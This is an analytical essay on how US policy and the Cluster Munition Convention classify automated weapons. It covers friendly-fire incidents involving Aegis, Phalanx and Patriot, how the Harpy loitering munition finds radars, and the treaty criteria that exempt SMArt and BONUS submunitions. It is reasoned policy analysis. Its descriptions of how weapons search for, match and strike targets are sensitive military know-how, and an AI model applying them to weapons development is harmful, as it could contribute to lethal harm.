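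On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis had detected and tracked the airliner correctly, and its recorded data showed the plane climbing. But members of the crew reported a descending F-14 fighter, and the captain gave the order to fire. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the equipment had worked as designed and blamed the errors on stress and the expectation of an attack. People made the fatal decision, but the displays did not help them, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude.

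In October 1989 the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone during an exercise. As the drone fell, the gun engaged it again, and some rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer. The crew had chosen to shoot at the drone, but the gun's own checks triggered the second burst. This was plainly an unintended engagement under the 2012 definition, but less obviously one under the 2023 definition, because the gun was firing at the drone when it hit the ship.

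In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired a missile towards the battleship USS Missouri, whose crew launched chaff, metallic strips that confuse radar. On the nearby frigate USS Jarrett, a Phalanx that its crew had set to automatic mode fired at the chaff without anyone deciding that it should, and four rounds hit Missouri.

In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice. The ship's gun locked on to the aircraft instead of the target. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. Both crew members of the aircraft ejected and survived.

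Patriot can wait for an operator to approve each launch or fire automatically unless someone intervenes. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet did not respond to the friend-or-foe query, and the American crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both British airmen. The crew decided to launch, but they based that decision almost entirely on the software's classification.

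On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the software had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order an attack, and the battery fired because it was in automatic mode.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

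On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected. As with Iran Air 655, the automatic mode was not to blame. The captain ordered the shot, believing the jet was an incoming cruise missile. Navy investigators faulted that decision, along with the ship's training and identification equipment.

These weapons have also worked as intended. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to destroy a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away, the kind of last-moment defence the gun was built for. A list of accidents also leaves out the many thousands of hours in which nothing went wrong, and nobody has published an accident rate that would allow a fair comparison with manually controlled guns.

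Even so, "without controversy" is wrong about Aegis. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner, and the case was settled in 1996, when the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to victims' families. The claim about *legal* controversy holds up better, if it means that states have not disputed whether a weapon may lawfully select its target. Iran objected to the destruction of an airliner, and would have had the same complaint if sailors had aimed the missiles by hand.

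But the legal claim does little to justify skipping a safety review. The Pentagon needs evidence that familiar defensive weapons are safe enough in their familiar role. Decades of use provide some of that evidence, including knowledge of how the weapons fail. That history provides much less evidence about a launcher with a distant supervisor or an automatic cannon on an uncrewed vehicle, but the 2023 text exempts those too.

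### Does a low level of control become the norm?

International relations researchers Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts drew a harsher lesson in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They used open sources to catalogue the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined several failures, including Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns. They found that militaries had added automation gradually over decades and left operators with a smaller but harder job. Operators are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, often without a clear picture of the situation, a full understanding of how the machine reached its result, or time to question it.

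Their larger claim is that when many states operate weapons in this way and few people object, the practice becomes the norm for how much human control is acceptable, before diplomats have agreed on any standard. Exempting air defences as uncontroversial would then leave old weapons alone and also give the designers of new ones a low standard to point to.

The 2024 American submission contains the main counterargument to Bode and Watts, though it is not a reply to them. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can hit incoming projectiles with far greater speed and accuracy than a human gunner, so less human involvement may be "more appropriate". The United States also distinguishes judgment from control. A commander who decides where and when to activate a weapon may exercise sound judgment without controlling each shot. Automation can also free an operator to think about the wider situation.

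This is convincing for a missile a few seconds from a ship, but less so for the Tornado, where the hard part was identifying the object. The submission concedes that an operator who reflexively approves a machine's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment", which is close to what Bode and Watts found in air defence crews.

Because they chose failures to examine, their study cannot show how often supervision works. Iran Air 655 is also weak evidence against automation, because people made the error despite correct tracking data. Their prediction about norms has held up better. Much as they warned, the practice of using these weapons has become a legal argument. In the same submission, the United States cites decades of state practice with Aegis and Patriot as confirmation that the law of war permits weapons that select and engage targets.

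### The revision ordered in 2026

The exemption may change again. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, and ordered annual reviews of it after that. No update seems to have appeared by early December, which leaves the 2023 text and both of its exemptions for supervised defences in force.

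The order does not mention those exemptions, and its aims could support either narrowing or widening them. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable and controllable. The yearly review may matter more than the missed deadline. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Officials could use the yearly review to check whether each exemption still makes sense, or to add a new exemption each time.

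Some in Congress worry that a faster process might cause accidents. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the department would balance rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries might manipulate autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm (Gallego 2026). His question is reasonable, because Patriot batteries have mistaken friendly jets for missiles without enemy interference and might do so more often if an enemy were trying to cause it.

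Demand for defensive weapons of this type is growing. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on 28 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to speed up approvals for weapons that protect American bases and other sites from drones, and to treat delays as operational risks. His memo names lengthy safety reviews as one of the bottlenecks. An automatic gun that shoots down drones over a staffed base, with an operator watching, would probably qualify for the same exemption as Phalanx, so it would skip the senior review while the Pentagon was trying to shorten the other checks.

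## Anti-radiation loitering munitions and the semi-autonomous line

American policy excludes mines from its autonomy rules and exempts Phalanx from the senior review, but it gives neither exemption to radar-hunting drones such as Israel's Harpy. Harpy dates from the 1980s and several countries own it, so age alone does not exempt a weapon. Harpy has no exemption because of where the policy draws the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Most homing missiles count as semi-autonomous and Harpy does not, although its sensor may be no more sophisticated than theirs.

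### How Harpy finds a radar

Air-defence batteries use radar to find aircraft, but a radar reveals its position whenever it transmits. An anti-radiation weapon homes in on the transmission, so the obvious defence is to stop transmitting. A fast missile cannot stay in the area until the radar transmits again. According to the National Museum of the USAF's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow*, North Vietnamese crews defeated radar-seeking missiles in the Vietnam War by turning their radars off and on.

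Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), can attack a radar without anyone approving the strike. Before launch, its crew programs a route, an area to circle and the radio frequencies of the radars they want to destroy. The drone launches from a canister on a truck or ship, flies to the area and circles there, comparing the signals it receives with the stored frequencies. When it finds a match, it dives on the source and detonates a high-explosive warhead. If the radar goes silent during the dive, Harpy breaks off and resumes circling. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". IAI says on its website that crews can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

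*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists Harpy with an endurance of nine hours and a range of 200 kilometres, while *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) puts the range at 500 kilometres. The figures may measure different things, because the catalogue's companion study, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), describes the 200 kilometres as a communication range. At its top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, Harpy would cover even 500 kilometres in less than three of its nine hours.

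Besides Israel, the catalogue lists China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users of Harpy, and Chile may have bought it too. Scharre and Horowitz mention an allegation that China reverse-engineered its own version. Taiwan has developed a very similar drone, the Chien Hsiang, and planned to have 104 by 2025. Its developers told reporters the resemblance was a coincidence. IAI has kept improving Harpy. A 2016 version detects more frequencies and, if it cannot find its target, can attack a secondary one or ditch in a chosen spot.

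The United States worked on the same idea in the 1980s. Northrop's Tacit Rainbow was a small jet-powered missile that bombers or fighters would launch in swarms ahead of a raid. Each missile would fly to a programmed area, look for radars and attack any that transmitted. If a radar went quiet, the missile would keep patrolling while its fuel lasted. Keeping the radar off would protect the raid just as well as destroying the radar. The missile was first launched from the air in July 1984, and the programme stayed secret until 1987. By then it was far over budget, and *Northrop AGM/BGM-136 Tacit Rainbow*, an entry in an online missile directory, attributes this mainly to trouble with the seeker software. The government cancelled the programme in 1991, a year before production was due to start.

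### The semi-autonomous category

Under the 2023 directive from the US Department of Defense, a weapon is semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The machine may do nearly everything else, including detecting, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the ones the operator has selected, timing the shot and guiding the weapon to its target. A semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode is exempt from senior review even when its targets are people, whereas the exemptions for supervised defences exclude weapons that target people.

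A "specific target group" is a discrete group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a class or model of target. The US Department of Defense used the phrase in 2012 without defining it, so for a decade an official could have argued that choosing a model of tank counted as selecting a specific target group.

The directive has a separate clause for homing missiles. Some lock on to the target before launch, so the operator's choice is clear. Others have to fly most of the way first, because the target is beyond the range of the seeker, the sensor that guides the missile in. When the seeker switches on, the missile homes in on whatever it detects that fits its target type. The directive still counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect only the targets they selected. Scharre and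 Horowitz give the example of a pilot who fires at an aircraft that is too far away to see and appears only in radar data. The pilot launches the missile so that no other aircraft should be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

The clause sets no minimum probability that the missile will hit its intended target. Good procedures leave little doubt about what it will hit when a warship is alone at sea. In a busy strait, a crew could follow the best procedures available and still have poor odds of hitting the right ship, but the missile would arguably remain semi-autonomous.

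The 2023 revision also dropped a safeguard from the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. The 2012 version required these weapons to be designed not to select new targets on their own if they lost contact with the operator. A weapon intended to do so would presumably count as autonomous anyway, so the change matters most for designs whose makers gave little thought to losing contact.

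### Three launches

The American counterpart to Harpy is the high-speed anti-radiation missile, or HARM, which an aircraft fires at a radar. If a crew detects a radar transmitting from a hilltop and launches a HARM at it, the crew has selected an individual target and the missile only has to reach it. The HARM is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon, even though it cannot take further orders after launch.

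Now suppose no radar is transmitting from the hilltop. The crew has seen yesterday's photographs of a battery there and expects its radar to come on as their aircraft approach, so they fire the same missile early. If they mean to hit that battery, and no other radar is likely to be transmitting where the seeker will search, the launch still seems to fit the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, because they have selected an individual target, even though they haven't detected it. But if they mean to hit whatever radar comes on in the area, they have chosen only a place and a class of target, and the missile operates as an autonomous weapon for the next few minutes. Identical launches can therefore be classified differently depending on what the crew intended. The directive does not say how sure an operator must be that a target is there, or how recent the information must be.

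Harpy's crew sends it to search an area for any radar on certain frequencies. They may not know how many radars are there, or whether there are any. The crew chooses only a class of target, like a model of tank, and the drone selects the individual radar, so Harpy is autonomous. A crew could also launch it at one radar they had already located, but Harpy would still count as autonomous because, as with Aegis, one autonomous mode is enough.

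None of the exemptions for autonomous weapons fits Harpy either. Both defensive exemptions require an operator who can stop an engagement, and the basic Harpy's crew does not supervise it after launch. IAI developed a data link for it in the early 2000s, but even a supervised Harpy would be searching for radars in enemy territory, which is not the "local defense" that exempts Phalanx. The looser exemption, for defending uncrewed vehicles, is a closer call because someone might argue that a supervised Harpy flying ahead of a group of drones was defending them. That would be a very broad reading of "defending", though the exemption does not limit how far away the defending weapon may be.

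The remaining exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The 2012 version gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example, and its glossary listed anti-radiation weapons as a means of electronic attack. But a drone that explodes plainly uses kinetic force, and the 2023 exemption no longer mentions electronic attack.

A US weapon like Harpy would therefore need senior review. This requirement caused the Pentagon little difficulty because its forces had no such weapon when it wrote the policy. Tacit Rainbow never entered service, and the Navy had retired a loitering anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile in the 1990s. The directive does not apply to the countries that own Harpy.

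The exemption for mines makes the result look odder. Scharre and Horowitz considered sea mines that release a homing torpedo "arguably, more similar to loitering munitions than to traditional mines", because the torpedo can pursue a target that no person chose. Yet these anti-submarine mines are exempt from every requirement that anti-radiation loitering munitions must meet.

### Whether the operator's choice is enough

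Scharre and Horowitz were among the first to classify Harpy in detail. They sorted weapons by whether a person selects the specific targets, supervises a machine that selects them, or does neither. Harpy was the only loitering munition in operation that they placed in the last group. Scharre had led the drafting of the 2012 directive and Horowitz later ran the policy, so their reading is close to the official one. Their classification of Harpy is also stronger evidence because they believed that any definition covering large numbers of existing weapons was "almost certainly wrong". They called Harpy an isolated exception, though Boulanin and Verbruggen later counted four such weapons. In 2023, Bode and Watts wrote that experts widely regard Harpy as autonomous, but that it remains unclear whether any force has used it in an autonomous mode.

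The harder dispute concerns weapons classed as semi-autonomous. Mark Gubrud (2015), a critic of autonomous weapons who had debated the question with Scharre and Horowitz, objected that a semi-autonomous weapon can have every technical ability of an autonomous one. An operator can select the target before the weapon starts looking for it, and the weapon can then search for it on its own.

Gubrud's main example was the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, then entering production. In a promotional video by its maker, Lockheed Martin, the missile avoids unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, picks one ship from several and plans its final approach without contact with a person. The Pentagon confirmed to a *New York Times* reporter that it classed the missile as semi-autonomous.

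Gubrud argued that even when a person has chosen the target ship, a computer still has to decide whether the ship in front of the missile is the right one. It compares imperfect sensor data with a database, calculates how well they match and attacks if the score is high enough. Designers cannot require certainty, because the missile would then never attack anything. The missile could therefore destroy a cruise liner that scored too high, even if an officer had selected a cruiser. Gubrud wrote that a weapon doing what its user wanted "just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)", and he wanted to call any weapon autonomous if it completes an engagement without further human action.

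Scharre and Horowitz had already answered an earlier version of this argument. They replied that if having a seeker makes a weapon autonomous, then such weapons have existed since the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The whole debate would then be "a lot of fuss for nothing". They focus instead on what the operator knows and decides. A submarine crew fired the Wren at a ship they had found, since firing it into empty ocean would have wasted a torpedo, whereas Harpy's crew decides only to destroy whatever radars turn up. This difference matters in practice because a crew that knows its target can at least consider who else is nearby.

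This reply works well for short flights, where the hardware limits what the crew can sensibly do. According to Scharre and Horowitz, a HARM stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. If it finds no radar in that time, it runs out of fuel, so crews have a strong reason to fire only at targets they know about. Harpy can search for about 120 times as long if it lasts the full nine hours. But Scharre and Horowitz accept that, technically, loitering and guided munitions differ mainly in flight time and the area they cover. As missiles fly further and search better, the hardware limits the crew less, and the distinction depends more on procedure. Gubrud's objection is therefore strongest against missiles that fly far and search well, like the one he chose.

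One of his questions was whether an operator could specify a target by type. The 2023 directive has since ruled that out through its definition of a specific target group, but it leaves open how the missile should recognise the selected ship and how close the match must be.

Gubrud did not want to ban everything he called autonomous. He wrote that the simplest solution would be grandfathering, along the lines of "No guns allowed, except for antiques", but he preferred a treaty that listed the permitted classes and set limits on each. Short-range defences against incoming munitions could stay if people supervised them, while weapons that hunt for targets would be banned or strictly capped. Scharre and Horowitz would define autonomous weapons to exclude homing missiles, so nobody would have to justify exempting them. Under Gubrud's approach, negotiators would have to name and justify each exception.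 Such a treaty would be harder to negotiate, but the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile would be open to debate.

### What an inspector could check

A test based on what operators know suits a department that regulates itself, because the Pentagon writes the procedures, trains the crews and can examine its own mission records. Scharre and Horowitz stress that anyone classifying a weapon has to look at doctrine as well as technical specifications.

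A treaty inspector from another country would have much less evidence. The inspector could measure a missile's fuel tank and test its seeker, but a crew can fire the same HARM at a known radar or into a valley where they only suspect there is one. Even Harpy's owner could write a manual telling crews to launch it only at radars they had located, and then declare it semi-autonomous. The declaration would be hard to reconcile with IAI's advertising, but taking the drone apart would not disprove it.

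Gubrud suggested requiring an operator to act deliberately before each engagement, including whenever the weapon had to match an object on its sensors to the target selected earlier. An encrypted record would preserve the decision and the data behind it, so that inspectors could later check that a person had been in control. This could work for weapons with a live video link if states agreed to let outsiders see combat records, which is a lot to ask. For a missile out of contact, the record would end at launch, before the decision that worried Gubrud most. A record could also show that an operator pressed a button, but not that the operator understood what was on the screen.

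### Loitering munitions in Libya and Ukraine

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 types of loitering munition that at least 16 states had acquired by 2023. Most manufacturers said that an operator had to approve each strike, and most of the weapons reportedly let the operator call off an attack. If crews use them that way, they are semi-autonomous under the American test. Yet at least eight also appeared to have software for recognising targets or other objects. Bode and Watts concluded that the weapons they examined seemed to have a "latent capability" to find and strike targets without further human action. They relied on brochures, press reports and social media, so they could not establish what the software did or which modes forces had used.

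Outsiders may learn little about how a weapon was used, as the case of the Turkish Kargu-2, a small quadcopter, shows. In March 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used it a year earlier against retreating fighters. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon that its users had programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator. The panel gave the incident one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages. It wrote that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or" the autonomous weapons had hunted the fighters down, without making clear which did what.

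Before the report, the Kargu-2's manufacturer, STM, advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Afterwards it said that the operator fully controlled every strike and that autonomy was only for navigation. Bode and Watts document the change in marketing but no change in the drone. Under the American test, the new description would move the Kargu-2 from autonomous to semi-autonomous. The brochures don't show whether STM removed a capability, stopped mentioning it or exaggerated it in the first place.

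Russia has used a loitering munition called the KUB in Ukraine. Its operator can apparently either enter coordinates for the drone to fly to or load an image of a target for it to look for. Entering the coordinates of a known howitzer would count as selecting an individual target, whereas loading an image of a type of howitzer would only specify a class. In the second case, the drone would be autonomous unless someone confirmed the target before the strike, and Bode and Watts could not determine whether anyone does. Claims that the KUB uses AI to recognise targets are widespread, but Bode and Watts traced them to a company fact sheet that does not mention the KUB.

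Reports similarly conflict about Russia's Lancet-3. The drone has a video link that lets an operator inspect the target, but its maker also says it can locate and strike a target autonomously. Russia began using it in large numbers in October 2022. The catalogue was finished in April 2023, so it doesn't cover most of the war since then.

IAI now offers both kinds of control in one weapon, the Mini Harpy, which carries a radar seeker and a camera. IAI lists it as "Fully Autonomous & MITL" (man in the loop). In its brochure, IAI (2025) says the weapon can automatically search for and engage stationary and moving targets "of all types", and presents human control as a way to avoid collateral damage. American rules would treat the Mini Harpy as autonomous because it has both modes. A rival drone with the same abilities could count as semi-autonomous if its maker advertised only the man-in-the-loop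 mode and its users intended to use only that mode.

Bode and Watts want states to require a person to assess each target in real time, and to limit how long such weapons may operate and over how large an area. Inspectors could at least estimate endurance from a weapon's fuel or battery, whatever its crew intended. But a one-hour limit would rule out Harpy and still allow the Kargu-2, which flies for 30 minutes, and the Lancet-3, which flies for 40.

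## Sensor-fuzed submunitions: exempted by technical criteria

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells or rockets that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives called submunitions. But it exempts some whose submunitions use their own sensors to find vehicles. The exemption depends mostly on features that an inspector could count, weigh or find inside the weapon, whereas the American test for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what a crew intended, which an inspector cannot see.

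Most submunitions explode on impact, wherever they land, and the duds can kill people years later. A sensor-fuzed submunition scans the ground as it falls and fires only if it detects something that matches its target profile.

### How the submunitions find a vehicle

The Franco-Swedish BONUS is a 155 mm artillery shell that carries two submunitions. According to *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021), after a crew fires the shell at an area, it ejects two containers between 800 and 2,200 metres above the ground, which slow down and release the submunitions. Each submunition unfolds wings that make it spin 15 times a second while it falls at 45 metres a second. Because it spins at an angle, its sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral. They cover 32,000 square metres, about four and a half football pitches, in under four seconds.

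BONUS detects infrared radiation, and the Mk II version also measures an object's shape with a laser. The submunition fires only if the object's height, width and heat match a stored profile. It then detonates a charge behind a dish of tantalum, a dense metal. The explosion folds the dish into a slug that flies at more than two kilometres a second and can pierce over 130 mm of armour from up to 200 metres away. A submunition that finds no match destroys itself after a set time or on impact.

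The German SMArt 155 shell also carries two submunitions, but they hang from parachutes and combine infrared sensors with radar. Parachutes simplify the design, though they make the submunitions more sensitive to wind and may slow their fall, giving the enemy more time to react.

The American weapon is a bomb, the CBU-97, which becomes the CBU-105 when crews add a guidance kit. It ejects ten canisters, called BLU-108s, which descend by parachute. Near the ground, each canister drops its parachute, fires a small rocket that spins it and lifts it again, and releases four disc-shaped Skeets, 40 in all. Each Skeet searches its own patch of ground with infrared and laser sensors. If it finds a target, it fires a copper slug at it, along with 16 smaller slugs that spread the damage to nearby trucks and people. A Skeet that finds nothing destroys itself after eight seconds or at about 15 metres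 above the ground, and if that fails, its battery soon runs out.

With all three weapons, a person chooses where to aim and the sensors determine which vehicle gets hit.

### How the exemption came about

The treaty came out of the Oslo Process, a series of conferences that Norway started after CCW talks on cluster munitions stalled. Borrie's *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (2008) recounts that 46 states agreed in Oslo in February 2007 to ban, by the end of 2008, cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". That wording left room to argue that some cluster munitions did not cause such harm.

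Germany made such an argument two months later, when it circulated a draft CCW protocol under which armies would phase out munitions that saturate an area and replace them with sensor-fuzed ones. According to *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), campaigners thought the draft too weak, and some states objected that they could not obtain or afford the technology. A 2002 American memo had estimated that a SMArt shell would cost $50,000 to $60,000.

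About 15 states, mostly American allies, became known as the "like-minded". Denmark, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were especially active. They worried, among other things, that the ban would cover sensor-fuzed weapons they owned or wanted. Norway sided with them on this point and wanted to keep BONUS legal.

A much larger group, nicknamed the "tee-total" states and including most of the African and Latin American participants, wanted no exemption for any explosive submunition. Costa Rica, Jamaica, Kenya, Lebanon, Mexico and Zambia were particularly active in the detailed talks. The Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigned for the ban, would also have preferred no exemption. Its negotiators argued that states could justify an exemption only for weapons that did not have the effects of cluster munitions.

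Much of the evidence concerned a different weapon, the M85, a small Israeli submunition that has a self-destruct mechanism but no sensor for finding targets. Several of the like-minded countries owned versions of it and wanted to exempt submunitions that self-destructed or had a low enough failure rate. Norwegian People's Aid recalls that manufacturers' tests had shown failure rates as low as 1%, which persuaded many countries, including Norway, to buy it. At an expert meeting in 2007, a Swiss official was pressed to explain his country's confidence in its M85s and eventually cited their assembly in Switzerland.

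King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, compared Norwegian test data on the M85 submunition with what remained in southern Lebanon after Israel used it there in 2006. According to Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, they concluded that the failure rate in combat was probably around 10%. They presented the study to the Vienna conference in December 2007, and the case for exempting weapons by their failure rate never regained support.

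The M85 study provided no direct evidence about sensor-fuzed weapons. Nobody had fired SMArt or BONUS in a war, so nobody had counted their duds. The draft treaty covered everything with explosive submunitions unless someone could justify an exclusion, which put the burden of proof on the like-minded. But Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who ran the talks on the definition, also intended to question the tee-total states. One question he planned to ask them was "Can you point to problems that have arisen from this weapon?" The lack of combat use helped the supporters of SMArt and BONUS, because the tee-total states would have to answer no.

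Ove Dullum, a Norwegian defence scientist who co-wrote the M85 study, suggested using weight to simplify the definition and close loopholes. French officials realised that an upper weight limit would also exempt their APACHE runway-attack weapon from the ban. MacKay's first text at the final conference, in Dublin in May 2008, had no weight limits, but Norway reintroduced them in the second week. On 30 May, 107 governments adopted the treaty.

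The final criteria exempted SMArt and BONUS and banned the American bomb. Textron, which makes the bomb, had briefed researchers and campaigners on why it did not cause the usual harm, but the United States stayed away from the negotiations. Germany, France and Sweden, whose companies make the two exempt shells, took part. Even if nobody chose the limits to suit particular weapons, these three countries could object to any limit that would have banned their own shells.

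The negotiators refused to grandfather older munitions. Germany, Slovakia and Switzerland proposed transition periods in which armies could keep using banned munitions while they bought replacements. Nearly 60 speeches followed in Dublin, all against the idea. Members must destroy their stocks within eight years, though they can ask for more time. The treaty exempts sensor-fuzed weapons by type, regardless of age.

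### The five criteria

Under Article 2(2)(c) of the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), a munition must have all five listed characteristics to escape the ban. The American bomb has only three, so it is not exempt, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster munitions* also concludes.

| Criterion | SMArt 155 | BONUS Mk II | CBU-97/105 |
|---|---|---|---|
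| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Yes (2) | Yes (2) | **No (40)** |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Yes (6–7 kg) | Yes (6.5 kg) | **No (3.4 kg)** |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the smaller slugs may hit other things |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
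| Result | Not a cluster munition | Not a cluster munition | Cluster munition, banned |

The figures are from Jenzen-Jones, whose report gives two weights for the SMArt submunition, 6–7 kg in the main text and 36–37 kg in a specification box. The lower figure must be right, because two submunitions at the higher weight would outweigh the whole 47.3 kg shell that carries them.

Whether the treaty bans the American bomb depends on what counts as a submunition. Textron does not count the Skeets. If the canisters were the submunitions, the bomb would have ten, one more than the five criteria allow. But each canister weighs 29 kg, and the treaty's basic definition covers only munitions that release explosive submunitions of less than 20 kg, so the bomb might fall outside the ban without having to meet the criteria. Jenzen-Jones rejects this reading because the weapon releases the Skeets and they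 work by detonating, which is how the treaty defines an explosive submunition.

Small differences in design can determine whether the treaty bans a weapon. A BLU-108 dropped by itself would release only four Skeets, but it still wouldn't qualify for the exemption because each Skeet is 600 grams too light. Russia's SPBE-D submunition is heavy enough, at about 17 kg, but by Jenzen-Jones's reading, the treaty bans a bomb that carries 15 of them and permits a rocket that carries five.

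### What the criteria measure

According to the treaty, the criteria are meant to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". Limiting the number of submunitions restricts how widely one shell can spread its explosions and how many duds it can leave. The two electronic features are meant to reduce the danger from duds. The reason for the minimum weight is less obvious, and one critic Jenzen-Jones quotes argued that neither the number nor the weight requirement had been shown to serve the treaty's purpose.

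Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* offers some support for the weight limit, arguing that the small size of submunitions forces designers to trade reliability against effectiveness. A heavier submunition may have room for a better fuze, but that does not explain why the limit is four kilograms. Like a compute threshold for AI models, the weight limit is easy to check but only a rough proxy for the danger.

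Under the third criterion, a weapon's ability to find a target by itself counts in its favour. An ordinary submunition hits whatever is beneath it, so the negotiators could regard one that fires only when its sensor detects a vehicle as safer for civilians. In the later debate about autonomous weapons, the same ability became the main concern, because no person chooses the particular vehicle that is hit. Both views can be right, since a Skeet may be safer than an ordinary bomblet for a farmer in a field but more dangerous than an aimed missile for a family in a car.

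The criterion requires a "single target object", which need not be military. Jenzen-Jones reports that older sensor-fuzed submunitions have a limited ability to distinguish military from civilian vehicles, though newer ones do better. MacKay's Dublin text also required each submunition to engage a target "within a pre-defined area". The final treaty omits those words, although a limit on area is one of the controls Bode and Watts now want for loitering munitions.

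The opening words of the exemption might offer some protection against weapons that meet every listed criterion but still cause indiscriminate harm. MacKay's text described characteristics "which minimise" a munition's area effect and the risk from duds. Campaigners suggested that a weapon with all of those characteristics would still be illegal if it caused these effects anyway. That argument is harder to make under the final text, in which the munition has the characteristics "in order to avoid" such effects, because this reads more like a statement of purpose than a sixth criterion.

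### Yemen, Iraq and Ukraine

The American bomb, which failed the criteria, has the best-documented record of failures in the field. On 27 April 2015, Saudi-led coalition aircraft dropped CBU-105s near al-Amar in northern Yemen on its weekly market day. A witness quoted by The World (2015) said people saw the parachutes and fled, abandoning their produce, cars and livestock. Human Rights Watch investigators later visited the site and found a canister with two Skeets still attached. One witness said one of the people wounded was a fighter, while others, including staff at two hospitals, said at least two were civilians.

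At least three attacks in Yemen left canisters with Skeets still attached, according to Eurasia Review's *Yemen*. The US government had claimed that less than 1% of the weapon's submunitions failed. Human Rights Watch reports that the government considered the weapon the only cluster munition in its active inventory that met its standard for duds. The weapon therefore met a standard based on claimed failure rates even though the treaty banned it.

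The finds show that the weapon sometimes fails, but they do not disprove the 1% claim, because nobody knows how many Skeets worked. Skeets still attached to their canisters are probably less dangerous than ordinary duds, since a Skeet cannot arm until its canister has spun up and released it. Bomb-disposal experts told Jenzen-Jones that the weapon's unexploded submunitions were "orders of magnitude safer" than other types.

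Even so, Yemen exposed a weakness in the treaty's criteria, which require certain safety features but set no limit on how often those features may fail. The CBU-105 had both required electronic features. It failed to meet the criteria because of the number and weight of its Skeets, which had no obvious connection with what went wrong in Yemen.

SADARM, an American shell that meets the criteria, carries two submunitions of 13.6 kg each. The US Army fired 108 SADARM shells in Iraq in 2003 and destroyed 48 vehicles. If one submunition destroyed each vehicle, about 22% of the 216 submunitions destroyed a target. Submunitions that found no target should have destroyed themselves, but Human Rights Watch photographed at least one that had failed to function.

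Jenzen-Jones wrote in 2021 that no one had yet used SMArt or BONUS in combat. Ukrainian forces have since fired both. Videos of burning tanks can show that the sensors work, but the treaty's criteria are mainly about what happens to submunitions that find no target. Checking that would take a survey on the ground, as was done in Lebanon. Without one, the evidence for the exemption is largely design features and manufacturers' tests, and such tests greatly underestimated how often the M85 would fail.

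### Semi-autonomous, autonomous or neither

SMArt and BONUS fall outside the treaty's definition of a cluster munition, but they could still be autonomous weapons. Under the American test, that depends on whether an operator has selected the target or a specific group of targets. An observer who sees a column of tanks on a road and calls for BONUS has selected a specific group, and the sensors only determine which tank each submunition hits. If no other vehicles are nearby, "semi-autonomous" seems right. The submunitions also search for only seconds, so the observer's information has much less time to go out of date than it would with Harpy.

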